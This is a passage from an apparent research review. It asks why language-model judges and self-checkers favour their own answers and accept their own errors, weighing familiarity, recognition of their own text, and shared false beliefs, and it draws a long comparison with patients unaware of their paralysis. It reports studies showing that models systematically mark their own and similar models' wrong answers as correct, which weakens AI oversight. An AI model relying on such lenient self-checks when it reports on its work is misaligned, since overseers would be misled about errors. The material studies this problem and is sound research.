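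Mahbub and Feng then set style against belief by swapping the reasons. The judge wrote a reason for its rival's correct option, and the rival wrote one for the judge's wrong option. After the swap, the three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option, while the two weaker ones became less likely to. The stronger models may have let their own writing outweigh their original opinion, or they may have responded to better arguments, since it is easier to write a good reason for a right answer than for a wrong one.

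Żatuchin describes the same difficulty in an earlier experiment by Tan and colleagues, where models answered questions using two passages, one retrieved from documents and one written by a model. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, much larger than with the product descriptions. But a passage that a model writes about a question restates what the model already believes, so the experiment cannot separate a preference for its own text from a preference for text it agrees with. The product descriptions avoided this problem because the human and model versions used the same facts.

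Because the preference returns, it is also less clear what a remedy should aim for. A judge has to use its beliefs about the right answer, and those beliefs will favour the answer they produced. Mahbub and Feng conclude that eliminating the preference completely is unrealistic, and that a better aim is to stop judges from relying too heavily on their prior beliefs.

### Changing the judge's internal state

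Steering changes the judge's activations without changing the text. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B compare its own one-sentence news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They called Llama's choice of its own summary biased when a majority of three other models preferred GPT-3.5's, and justified when the majority agreed with Llama.

They built steering vectors in two ways. For the first, they subtracted the judge's average activations before biased choices from its average activations before unbiased ones. For the second, they trained a vector to make the judge choose GPT-3.5's summary in cases where the judge had been biased. They compared both with DPO fine-tuning. The table gives the share of decisions each method reversed when the summaries had no author labels. The last row, added here for comparison, is a hypothetical judge that always picks the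 rival's summary.

| Method | Biased choices | Justified choices of its own summary | Correct choices of the rival's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Trained vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Always picking the rival's summary | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The study's main result, the 97% in the first column, is much less impressive given the other columns. The difference of averages behaved much like a rule to reject the judge's own summary. The trained vector reversed about half of the good decisions, which is no better than chance. Neither method found a direction that separates bias from a justified preference. Barzdukas and colleagues suggest that the judge may represent the two in different or nonlinear ways. They also note that position bias interfered with the vectors.

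The label "biased" is doubtful as well. In a check of 283 decisions, human raters agreed with the three reference models on 84.7% of the choices labelled justified but only 43.8% of those labelled biased. If the human raters are right, the judge's own summary was the better one in more than half of the cases labelled biased, and reversing those choices would make the judge worse.

The experiment also can't separate recognition from familiarity, because both vectors came from the judge's choices. It shows that researchers can push a judge away from its own summaries, whatever led it to choose them.

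### Which account each result favours

| Result | Favours | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Same-family lift shrinks after adjusting for likelihood | Familiarity | Shared tastes that also make text predictable |
| Preference remains among the most familiar code | A cause besides familiarity | Own code is still the most familiar in the group |
| Judges are more lenient with code they recognise | Recognition | A mistaken belief that the code works |
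| No average preference for unlabelled selections | Recognition, if the judges couldn't identify their selections | Opposite preferences cancel out |
| Labels change the scores of unchanged selections | A belief about authorship | Dislike of machine authorship |
| Synonyms and restyled code weaken the preference | Recognition or familiarity | A general shift away from wrong answers |
| Preference returns when both answers share a style | Shared beliefs | The paraphrase weakened the rival's answer |
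| Steering reverses biased and justified choices alike | None of the three | |

The label experiments give the strongest causal evidence, but most judges never see such labels. For unlabelled text, the evidence points to more than one cause. Wording matters in the synonym and code experiments, and the paraphrases suggest that belief can sustain the preference when the wording no longer differs. Recognition has the least independent support, because the preference often weakened without a matching fall in recognition.

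Awuni and colleagues suggest changing how predictable a response is while keeping its quality the same, an experiment that is still missing. Researchers could also leave the text unchanged and, while the model grades it, alter either the surprise signal that G. and Lindsey identified or the authorship signal that Ackerman and Panickssery found. If only one of them changed the grade, that would separate familiarity from recognition far better than rewording can.

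## Does familiarity make a model's own errors look correct?

Models often accept their own mistakes when they check their work, and in the best-controlled test they accepted them more readily than other models' mistakes. The main reason seems to be that the model still has the false belief that caused the error. It is unclear whether familiar wording also makes a model more likely to accept its errors, because the available studies don't vary the wording of those errors while holding both content and quality fixed.

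### Three ways to miss an error

Suppose a model writes a program that relies on a library function to return a sorted list, but the function doesn't sort anything. The model then reviews the program and judges it correct. The same mistaken belief about the function may have caused both the error and the approval. Or the model may have missed the error because every line was predictable to it, so nothing prompted a closer look. Or the program may appear in the model's own turn of the conversation, and the model may be less likely to correct something it has apparently already said.

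Only the second explanation, that the program reads smoothly to the model, is about familiarity as perplexity measures it. If that were the cause, rewording the program should make the mistake easier to spot. If the cause were a false belief, the model would also accept another model's program with the same mistake, however it was worded. If the cause were that the program appears in the model's own turn, moving it into the user's message should help. All three can operate at once when a model checks its own draft within the same conversation.

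### The errors that reach the page

A model is more likely to write an answer if it assigns that answer a high probability. Its errors are therefore mostly wrong answers to which it gave a high probability, and this affects the results when it checks them.

Suppose a writer starts with odds of 4 to 1 that a wrong answer is right, then checks it and finds evidence of 3 to 1 against it. Multiplying the two leaves odds of 4 to 3 in favour, or a probability of 57%, so the writer still accepts the answer. A reader who starts with even odds and sees the same evidence ends at 1 to 3, or 25%, and rejects it.

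The writer is reasoning sensibly. If it is right four times out of five when it is this confident, it should keep an answer that fails a weak check. Using its earlier belief makes its judgments more accurate across all its answers, but less accurate on the wrong ones. Some theories explain in the same way why paralysed patients believe they have moved. The danger is a check that adds no new evidence. A model that solves the problem again from the same false belief will reach the same answer and may treat this as confirmation. If it counts its original reasons twice, its odds of being right go from 4 to 1 (80%) to 16 to 1 (94%).

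The same selection can make a model look biased towards itself. Suppose a model answers 50 questions, each with one tempting wrong answer. It gives that answer a probability of 0.8 on ten of the questions and 0.1 on the other forty. If it answers according to these probabilities, it will make about eight errors in the first group and four in the second. The average probability it gives to its own errors is then (8 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.1) / 12, or 57%. If another model is equally likely to make any of the 50 errors, the first model gives that model's errors an average probability of 24%. If the first model checked answers only by comparing them with its own beliefs, it would be much more lenient with its own errors, even if it didn't know who wrote them and ignored their style.

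Real errors seem to fit this pattern. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) looks at errors that a model repeats when it answers the same question several times. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their repeated errors were as common or more common. All four types of error-detection method in the study struggled to catch the repeated errors.

*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (2025) reports results for models that propose a solution and then verify it. On MATH500, the version with 70 billion parameters got 115 of the 500 problems wrong and accepted 100 of those wrong answers as correct. It also accepted all 385 of its right answers. The version with 8 billion parameters got 205 problems wrong but accepted only 70 of those answers.

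The larger model's good record on MATH500 can't fully explain its leniency. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, it solved only 7 of 30 problems but marked 25 of its 30 answers correct. The smaller model rejected all 30 of its own answers, including the only correct one. Neither model checked answers from any other source, so these figures don't show whether the larger model was lenient only with its own answers or with all answers.

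### Strong models and their remaining mistakes

The study by Chen, Wei and colleagues, introduced earlier for its measure of harmful self-preference, also measured how often a judge's preference for itself was justified. Among pairs with exactly one right answer,

legitimate share = pairs in which the judge picks its own answer and is right / all pairs in which it picks its own answer.

A judge can have a high legitimate share and a high harmful propensity at the same time. Suppose its own answer is right in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks its own answer in all 95 and in four of the other five. Its legitimate share is then 95/99, or 96%, but its harmful propensity is 4/5, or 80%.

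Strong models showed roughly this combination:

| Judge | MATH500: legitimate share | MATH500: harmful propensity | MMLU: legitimate share | MMLU: harmful propensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.8% | 32.7% | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84.0% | 57.5% | 41.2% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 95.2% | 59.5% | 77.2% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 97.7% | 71.0% | 79.8% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 97.3% | 86.2% | 84.1% | 73.5% |
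| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.6% | 34.3% | 88.8% | 73.4% |

Models that solved more problems were also better judges overall, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90 on the three tasks. But when their own answers were wrong, these models usually showed a stronger preference for them than weaker models did. The trend was weak on code, and Llama 3.3 70B was an exception on MATH500, where its preference for its own wrong answers was about as strong as that of a model with 3 billion parameters.

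The selection effect would produce this trend. A strong model has fewer false beliefs, and those that remain may be the ones it holds most firmly. Chen, Wei and colleagues describe the pattern as overconfidence, which fits this explanation. They did not measure how confident the models were when writing the answers, so the explanation is still a guess.

The harmful propensity also depended heavily on the rival. On MMLU, the four largest judges kept their own wrong answer in 90% to 100% of cases when the right one came from Llama 3.2 1B, a tiny model, but in only 11% to 27% when it came from GPT-4o. A fixed preference for familiar text would not vary this much between rivals. GPT-4o probably gave better reasons, which can outweigh even a strong prior belief, while some of Llama's right answers were probably lucky guesses with poor explanations. The averages in the table give all seven rivals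 equal weight, including weak ones that were rarely right when the judge was wrong, so some of the figures rest on very few questions.

Reasoning before the verdict reduced the harmful propensity, but by different amounts on different tasks. The figures below are averages for five judges.

| Task | Verdict only | Same judge, reasoning first | Long-reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (maths) | 50.2% | 29.3% | 21.7% |
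| MBPP+ (code) | 52.2% | 32.0% | 11.1% |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 65.9% | 54.1% | 48.8% |

The last column is not a fair test of longer reasoning, because its judges are different models, trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and they judged their own answers rather than the same ones. The first two columns compare the same judges on the same answers. There, reasoning cut the harmful propensity by about 40% on maths and code but by only 18% on MMLU. This difference makes sense if the problem is a false belief. A judge can get new evidence by redoing a calculation or tracing a program, but thinking longer about a fact it has wrong will often lead it to the same error. Roytburg and colleagues, as described earlier, did not reproduce the reduction on MMLU.

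### Checking one's own work and other models' work

Testing whether a model is especially lenient with itself requires comparing its checks of its own errors with its checks of other models' errors. The largest such comparison, *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), evaluated 37 models on nine sets of problems, including maths, Sudoku and factual questions. Each model checked solutions from itself, related models and unrelated models, and had to reason before giving its verdict.

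They measured the usefulness of a checker as

gain = share of accepted solutions that are right − share of all solutions that are right.

For example, suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and a checker accepts 90% of the right solutions and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.24), or 69%, of the accepted solutions are right, a gain of 9 points. If the checker accepted only 30% of the wrong solutions, the gain would be 22 points.

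Models gained least from checking their own work, somewhat more from checking related models' work, and most from checking unrelated models' work. As models became better at solving problems, they accepted more of their own wrong solutions and those of related models, but slightly fewer from unrelated models. In two generations of Qwen models, training for reasoning also made the checkers accept more of their own wrong solutions, although it made them more useful for checking other families' work.

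Part of the reason may be that strong models already check their work as they write. Lu and colleagues searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions, 73% of the DeepSeek models', and only 1% to 2% of Llama 3's and Qwen2.5's. This adds a second selection effect. If a model removes the errors it detects while writing, the errors that remain are ones its checks miss, so another check of the same kind will find little.

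However, the comparison doesn't account for how obvious the errors are. The unrelated solutions include blunders by much weaker models, so a strong model could judge them more harshly than its own solutions simply because their errors are easier to spot.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) corrected for this. They had six open models, each small enough to run on a single graphics card, answer questions about medical images from five datasets. Every model then checked all the wrong answers in a new conversation, without being told which model had written them. This produced 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 wrong answers. To isolate each checker's extra leniency towards its own errors, a regression adjusted for how lenient the checker was overall and how convincing each writer's errors were to all the checkers.

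All six models were more likely to accept a wrong answer when it was their own, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a checker that accepts 60% of other models' errors would accept between 78% and 93% of comparable errors of its own.

Jin and colleagues leave the cause open, but another of their experiments points to false beliefs. When a model answered the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases. Smooth wording in the earlier answer can't have caused this repetition. A false belief that leads the model to repeat an error would also explain why it accepts the error when reading it.

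When the researchers replaced the image with a similar one from the same dataset, 66% of the mistaken acceptances remained, along with 70% of the correct ones. Many verdicts therefore seem to have depended more on how plausible the answer sounded than on the details of the image.

In a smaller test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the checkers also accepted their own right answers more often than other models' right answers, by 5 to 14 percentage points. The preference was on average 7.1 points stronger for wrong answers, and Jin and colleagues conclude that a general preference for a model's own output can't fully explain the result. However, one model, Gemma 4, had a difference of 26 points, while the other five averaged about 3. In the odds-based analysis, no single model's difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

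We would also expect a model that checks answers against its own beliefs to prefer its own right answers, since it will rate some of the other models' right answers as unlikely.

This leniency can let errors persist through repeated revision. When each model revised its answers over five rounds using its own verdicts, 67% to 96% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, ended up wrong and accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up right.

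A better check seems to require a new observation. In one procedure, the model identified a visual detail on which its answer and an alternative disagreed. In a new conversation, it examined the image for that detail without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This procedure overturned 23.9% of the mistaken acceptances and 12.1% of the correct ones. It is far from reliable, but it helped more than it harmed in 25 of 30 combinations of model and dataset.

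### When different models make the same mistake

If false beliefs are the main cause, a model should also be lenient when judging other models that hold the same beliefs. Such models are common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices among the wrong options would agree a third of the time. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices.

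Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, were more likely to make the same errors. So were accurate models, even after adjusting for company and architecture. Some of this agreement may come from questions with an incorrect answer key, since good models will then be marked wrong for giving the same correct answer.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that other models shared.

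To show what would happen if a judge relied only on its own answers, Kim and colleagues also used each judge's answers as the key for marking the other models. This overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, because a shared wrong answer counted as right. It underestimated more accurate models, because their correct answers were marked wrong wherever the judge had made a mistake. This method would give every judge a score of 100%. The judges read no text in this exercise, so neither recognition nor familiarity could have affected the scores.

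Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the idea with real verdicts. Nine judges decided whether free-text answers by 39 models were right, without an answer key. The researchers separately measured how similar each judge was to each model, using multiple-choice versions of the same questions:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

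The expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would agree. If both are right 70% of the time on questions with four options, they will agree on the right answer in 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of cases and on the same wrong one in 0.3 × 0.3 / 3 = 3%, for a total of 52%. If they actually agree in 76% of cases, their similarity is (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5. The full measure also uses the probabilities the models give to the options.

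All nine judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them. The correlations between score and similarity averaged 0.84, and remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after adjusting for the models' accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as right and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

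The similarity measure uses only which options the models choose, so it reflects shared knowledge and mistakes more directly than shared style. But models that choose similar options may also write in similar styles, and the judges read the free-text answers, so style could still have affected their judgments. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which would make it harder to find a checker that doesn't make the same ones.

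Models share some errors, but *Too Consistent to Detect* found that the errors one model repeats often differ from those of other models. Adding information from a second model's internal activations made these repeated errors much easier to detect.

### What the swap control removes

Shared errors also change how we should read Roytburg and colleagues' control, which replaces a judge's wrong answer with another model's equally wrong one. The control can rule out favouritism, but the judge may still mistake its own error for a correct answer because of a false belief that both models share. Subtracting the control result then removes the effect we want to measure.

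For example, suppose a judge votes for a wrong answer 80% of the time if it believes the answer, and 40% of the time if it doesn't. Suppose too that it believes all its own wrong answers. The table shows what the control would measure if different shares of the replacements made the same mistake and the judge disbelieved the rest.

| Replacements with the same mistake | Votes for own errors | Votes for replacements | Excess |
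|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| 60% | 80% | 64% | 16 points |
| 87% | 80% | 75% | 5 points |
| 100% | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

Only the other models change from row to row. The judge's false beliefs always add 40 points to its votes for its own errors, and it always accepts four out of five of those errors. Yet the last three rows would all look like evidence that a judge's own errors are mostly not a special problem.

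A positive excess also need not mean that the judge favours its own text, since in the first row the whole excess comes from belief. The version of the control that kept only replacements with the same wrong final answer is useful here, because a false belief in that answer affects both texts equally. Three large models still showed some excess in this version, which could come from familiar wording, from recognising the text, or from the steps of the argument. Two models can reach the same wrong answer by different steps, and a judge may find its own more convincing.

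Neither version shows how familiarity and belief combine. The judge may find an answer with a shared error both predictable and believable, whoever wrote it, so changing the author can leave both unchanged.

### Moving the error to another turn

The third explanation, that a model overlooks errors because they stand in its own turn, is easier to test. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, placed identical errors either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply, then let the model continue. The errors ranged from "1 + 1 = 3" to faulty steps in long mathematical solutions. Tsui scored whether the model went on to reach the right answer and defined the "blind spot" as

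blind spot = 1 − accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's turn.

Across 14 open models without special training for reasoning, the average blind spot was 64.5%. This is a relative loss, so a model that recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 28.4% of those in its own turn would have a blind spot of 64.5%, although the difference is 51.6 percentage points.

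| Type of problem | Error in user's turn | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| School maths with planted errors | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder maths with errors from real solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models could correct many of these errors, since they did so when the errors seemed to come from the user. Adding the word "Wait" recovered most of the loss. But the tested models had not written any of the errors, and would probably have assigned many of them quite low probability. The experiment therefore tests the effect of the conversational role, and provides no evidence that familiarity makes mistakes harder to detect.

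It also differs from a request to check an answer, because a model that has just stated a result has to interrupt itself to correct it without being asked. Tsui found that ordinary training examples almost never contain words that mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while examples produced by reasoning models contain many. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 such examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models already had little or no blind spot, so the tendency to continue without correcting an error may matter less for the models of 2026.

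The role does affect the model's activations, and researchers can manipulate this effect. Tsui measured the difference between a model's activations when the error was in its own turn and when it was in the user's, then used it to shift the activations towards the user's side without changing the text. On school maths, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's recovery rate from 1.9% to up to 31.4%, compared with 2.8% for a random shift of the same size.

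*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that a model also rates incorrect code solutions more favourably when they appear in the model's own turn.

The result was very different for errors that models had really made. Tsui took wrong answers from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and showed each model its own wrong answers as if the user had written them. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. By construction, they had corrected none of these errors in their own turn, so moving the text to the user's turn helped a little.

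This low rate is what we would expect if the false belief or lack of skill that caused an error is still present when the model reads it. The rate can understate how often the models noticed their errors, because a model that rejects the wrong answer and then gives another wrong one also counts as a failure. The problems were also harder than average, since these small models had already failed them. Even so, the large blind spot for planted errors is a poor guide to how many real mistakes a change of role would fix.

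### What wording might add

The remaining possible explanation is the smoothness of the text. The most relevant correlation comes from Lu and colleagues, who compared solutions from 12 models by converting each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Checkers accepted more wrong solutions from models whose solutions resembled their own. The correlation was in the same direction when the researchers measured similarity by the probability of the text.

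Familiarity would predict this, but so would shared beliefs. Two solutions that make the same mistake by the same steps will have similar meanings and similar wording. Lu and colleagues prefer the first measure because the second reflects both how similar the two models are and how predictable the text is in general.

Mahbub and Feng's synonym experiment came closer to a direct test and suggests that wording has some effect, but the judges may have responded to the synonyms being less apt, not just less predictable. GPT-5's leniency towards its own failing programs is also inconclusive, because a misreading of the task could explain it.

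A proper test would use a model's own errors and vary their perplexity while keeping their content fixed. It could work as follows:

1. Collect wrong answers from a model on problems with a reliable answer key.
2. Have the model solve each problem several more times in new conversations, to see how often it repeats the error.
3. Write several versions of each wrong answer that make the same claims in the same order but differ in their perplexity to the model. Human readers should confirm that the versions are equally clear.
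4. Show the model one version at a time in a new conversation, always in the user's message, and record the probability with which it accepts the answer.
5. Do the same with right answers, and with other models' errors.

If familiar wording makes errors look correct, the model should accept the more predictable versions more often, even among errors it rarely repeats. It should also accept other models' errors more often when they are reworded to be predictable to it. If false beliefs explain the leniency, wording should make little difference, and the model's acceptance of an error should depend mainly on how often it repeats that error in step 2. Both explanations could be true, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes.

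The right answers matter because a preference for predictable text might make the model accept more answers of both kinds, right and wrong. The model would then be more lenient but no worse at telling them apart. Familiarity would be a more serious problem if it raised acceptance of errors more than acceptance of right answers.

The hardest part is changing the perplexity without making the text worse, and a second model could help. For each error, the researchers could look for two versions, one predictable only to the first model and one predictable only to the second. If each model judged the version more predictable to it more leniently, a difference in clarity could not easily explain the result, because both models would be reading the same two texts.

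## How far does the parallel with patients unaware of their paralysis hold?

Some people paralyzed on one side by a stroke insist that they can still move that side. On one account, the brain still predicts the intended movement, and this prediction outweighs the sight of the motionless limb. A model that accepts its own wrong answer because it still holds the belief that led to it is loosely similar. But the patient misses a large mismatch between prediction and evidence, whereas the model may have little mismatch to detect, because its own text mostly matches its predictions.

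### Unaware of paralysis

Anosognosia for hemiplegia is unawareness or denial of paralysis on one side of the body after brain damage. It usually follows damage to the right half of the brain, which paralyses the left side. According to *The neurological implications of metacognition* (2026), anosognosia occurs in 10–18% of patients with one-sided weakness soon after a stroke.

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* quotes the case of CR, a woman who never mentioned her paralysis and said her left arm moved without any problem. When an examiner asked her to move it, she tried, and after a few seconds she seemed satisfied with the result. A theory therefore has to explain both why patients like CR don't notice that the arm is still and why they believe it has moved.

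The condition varies a good deal. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou, in *Motor awareness in anosognosia for hemiplegia*, describe patients who deny the paralysis of an arm but admit that of a leg. Some admit they are paralysed but then try to walk, while others deny it but stay in bed. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness* (2011), what five of twelve patients said conflicted in this way with what they did, which suggests they had some awareness that didn't show in their answers. Three became more aware of the paralysis when they tried to act.

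### The intended movement

The account that invites the comparison with language models comes from research on normal movement. It has four steps:

1. The brain sends a command to the muscles and keeps a copy of it.
2. From the copy, it predicts what the movement will feel like.
3. A comparison process, the "comparator", checks the prediction against what the senses report.
4. Small mismatches lead to automatic corrections that people don't notice, while large ones reach awareness.

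If awareness of moving depends mainly on predicting the movement, a person whose comparator has failed will feel that an intended movement has happened. Theorists disagree about where the process breaks down. Frith, Blakemore and Wolpert proposed that patients predict the movement but lack the sensory information that would contradict the prediction. Berti and colleagues placed the damage in the comparator. Heilman proposed that patients form no intention to move, so they predict no movement and a still arm causes no mismatch. Jenkinson and Fotopoulou object that this can't easily explain why some patients feel they have moved.

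Fotopoulou, Tsakiris and colleagues (2008), in *The role of motor intention in motor awareness*, tested the effect of intention with a rubber hand that patients took for their own left hand. Four of the patients had anosognosia and four were aware of their paralysis. Patients were sometimes told to move the hand, and at other times expected either an experimenter to move it or no movement. The researchers then asked whether the left hand had moved.

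When the rubber hand stayed still, the patients with anosognosia were more likely to say it had moved if they had intended to move it themselves. They could tell it was still when they expected someone else to move it. Intention made no difference to the other four patients' answers. Because the hand was in the same place each time, poor attention to the left side can't explain the result. However, the groups were tiny, and the patients answered only yes or no.

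A drawing test does not rely on what patients say. When healthy people draw a line with one hand and a circle with the other, the line tends to bend into an oval. When patients with anosognosia drew lines with the working right hand while trying to draw circles with the paralysed left, their lines were distorted in a similar way. The effect was about as large as in healthy people who really moved both hands, and paralysed patients without anosognosia did not show it. *Bimanual coupling paradigm as an effective tool to investigate productive behaviors* takes such results as evidence that patients with anosognosia still plan movements for the paralysed arm.

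The ability to plan a movement doesn't by itself distinguish the two groups of patients, though. Jenkinson and colleagues asked people which half of a wooden handle their thumb would touch if they grasped it, and checked the answers against real grasps with the working hand. Answers for the paralysed arm matched about 80% of the time, both in the eight patients with anosognosia and in the ten without. Patients who know they are paralysed can evidently still imagine a movement, but perhaps they no longer initiate one.

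The evidence from muscles is more limited. Gold and colleagues asked one patient to squeeze with his paralysed hand and recorded no activity in the chest muscles on either side, which supports Heilman's account. But he could apparently squeeze a little, so his paralysis was not complete. In a later test, another patient's muscle at the back of the neck and shoulder tensed when she tried to reach with her paralysed arm, as it would in a person who intended to move.

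On this account, intending to move creates the illusion of moving, so trying to move should make patients less aware of their paralysis, but it sometimes makes them more aware. Adair and colleagues produced temporary anosognosia in four people by injecting a barbiturate before epilepsy surgery. Three became more aware of the paralysis after trying to move, and the fourth did when also able to see the arm. Another patient, whose anosognosia had lasted more than a year, tried to lift his arm and said, "oh, dear me, it's not moving", but his awareness soon faded.

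### Weighing a prediction against the senses

One way to describe these findings is to treat belief as a weighted average. Kirsch, Mathys and colleagues (2021), in *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now*, use a standard formula for this:

new estimate = prior + [w(evidence) / (w(prior) + w(evidence))] × (evidence − prior).

The weights are *precisions*, the inverse of uncertainty. A precise signal is one the brain treats as reliable. If 1 stands for "the arm moved" and 0 for "it did not", a patient who expects movement but senses none has an expectation of 1 and a sensation of 0.

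| Weight on the expectation | Weight on the sensation | Calculation | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 1 + (1/10) × (0 − 1) | 0.9 |
| 1 | 9 | 1 + (9/10) × (0 − 1) | 0.1 |

Both rows have the same expectation and sensation, and only the weights differ. The first patient concludes that the arm almost certainly moved, and the second concludes that it almost certainly didn't.

An estimate of 0.9 isn't irrational in itself. Someone who has been able to move their arm for sixty years has good reason to expect it to move, just as a usually reliable model may be right to keep an answer that fails a weak check. The belief is strange because it persists after so many failures. If each failed attempt has a weight of 1 and the patient remembers them all, the estimate after n attempts is 9 / (9 + n). It falls to 0.5 after nine attempts and to 0.1 after 81, which a patient on a stroke ward might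 reach within days. A strong expectation can explain why a patient misjudges one attempt, but a lasting delusion needs a further explanation, such as failures not affecting the patient's later beliefs.

Kirsch and colleagues found signs of this. They studied 26 people paralysed by a right-hemisphere stroke, 11 with anosognosia and 15 without. Patients predicted on a scale from 0 to 10 how well they could do a two-handed task, such as putting on gloves. They then tried it for up to a minute, rated the attempt and made a new prediction. The researchers ran the test once with the objects on the patient's right and once with them on the left, which such patients often neglect.

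Before trying, the patients with anosognosia were far more optimistic than the others. After trying, most of them admitted that they had failed, whichever side the objects were on. Their new predictions stayed close to this low rating when the objects were on the right, but rose well above it when the objects were on the left, so patients who had just admitted failing to put on the gloves said that they could do it. The average patient could therefore notice a failure without learning from it.

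The researchers estimated precision in the formula in two ways, from the patients' own confidence ratings and from their scores on tests of *neglect*, the failure to attend to one side of space. On the left, the version with neglect scores came closer to the predictions patients actually made. But the difference between the two sides was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). Both measures are also indirect, and no study here has directly measured how much weight the brain gives a signal.

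*Noisy visual feedback training impairs detection of self-generated movement error* (Preston and Newport, 2014) reports that healthy people also became less likely to detect errors in their own movements after practising with unreliable visual feedback. The weighting account would predict this, since a signal that has proved unreliable should count for less.

### Other explanations of anosognosia

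The oldest alternative is that patients never receive the evidence, because they have lost feeling in the limb or neglect that side of space. Vuilleumier (2004) reviews this idea in *Anosognosia* and finds that unawareness of the paralysis doesn't correspond to the severity of the sensory loss. Neglect and unawareness often occur together, but each also occurs without the other. Neglect probably still contributes, as it seems to have done when Kirsch and colleagues' patients failed to learn from attempts on the left.

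Another explanation is that the truth is too painful to accept. *Case report of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (2022) describes work by Weinstein and Kahn, who asked relatives and close associates what stroke patients had been like before the illness. The patients with anosognosia had more often coped with trouble by denying it. This is weak evidence, because the illness may have changed how relatives remembered the patients. But one recovered patient said she had kept hoping she could move while she was unaware of her paralysis, and her mood dropped when she became aware of it.

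Denial could still explain the result of the false-hand experiment, because admitting that somebody else failed to move your hand isn't threatening. The drawing test is harder to explain that way, since a wish to be well wouldn't obviously bend the line a patient draws. Denial also doesn't easily explain why some patients admit that a leg is paralysed but deny that an arm is.

Brain scans support the idea that movement systems are involved, but don't rule out a role for other systems. Berti, Bottini and colleagues (2005), in *Shared cortical anatomy for motor, awareness and motor control*, compared the damaged areas in paralysed patients. Denial was associated with damage to the premotor areas, which help to plan movement, and to the motor and somatosensory areas. They suggest that the brain may monitor a function with the same network that carries it out. A nearby region, the supplementary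 motor area, was less affected or spared, according to *Discovering That Denial of Paralysis Is Not Just a Problem* (2005), a news article on the study. This could explain how patients still form intentions.

In a later study with a larger sample, *Anosognosia for Hemiplegia as a tripartite disconnection syndrome* (2019), Pacella, Foulon and colleagues analysed brain scans of 174 patients with a right-hemisphere stroke. Anosognosia was associated with disconnection in three networks: the premotor loop; the limbic system, which is important for emotion and memory; and the ventral attention network, which redirects attention to unexpected events. On this view, a faulty comparator would be only one part of the disorder.

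Two-factor theories of delusion reach a similar conclusion. *Anosognosia and the two-factor theory of delusions*, by Davies, Aimola Davies and Coltheart, and a later chapter, *Anosognosia for Motor Impairments as a Delusion*, propose that one impairment gives rise to the false belief and another keeps the patient from rejecting it. In the later chapter, the first is a fault in motor control and the second is a fault in evaluating beliefs. The second fault would also explain why the belief outlasts so many failed attempts to move.

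If patients generally have difficulty revising beliefs, the difficulty should also appear in tasks unrelated to movement. Vocat, Saj and Vuilleumier (2013), in *The riddle of anosognosia*, tested this with word riddles. Patients with and without anosognosia, and healthy people, guessed a word from a series of increasingly informative clues and rated their confidence after each guess. The patients with anosognosia were overconfident even when the clues gave them very little information. They often kept their last guess when a new clue contradicted it. All of them found the right word once the final clue made it obvious.

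Klingbeil, Mühlig and colleagues (2024), in *Undoubtedly unaware of homonymous hemianopia*, used the same riddles with 29 patients who had lost half their field of vision after a stroke. Twelve were unaware of the loss, and they were more confident after the first two clues than the other patients or healthy people were. Overconfidence may therefore contribute to more than one kind of unawareness. But it can't be sufficient to cause unawareness, because many overconfident people know whether they can see or walk.

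### Earlier comparisons with language models

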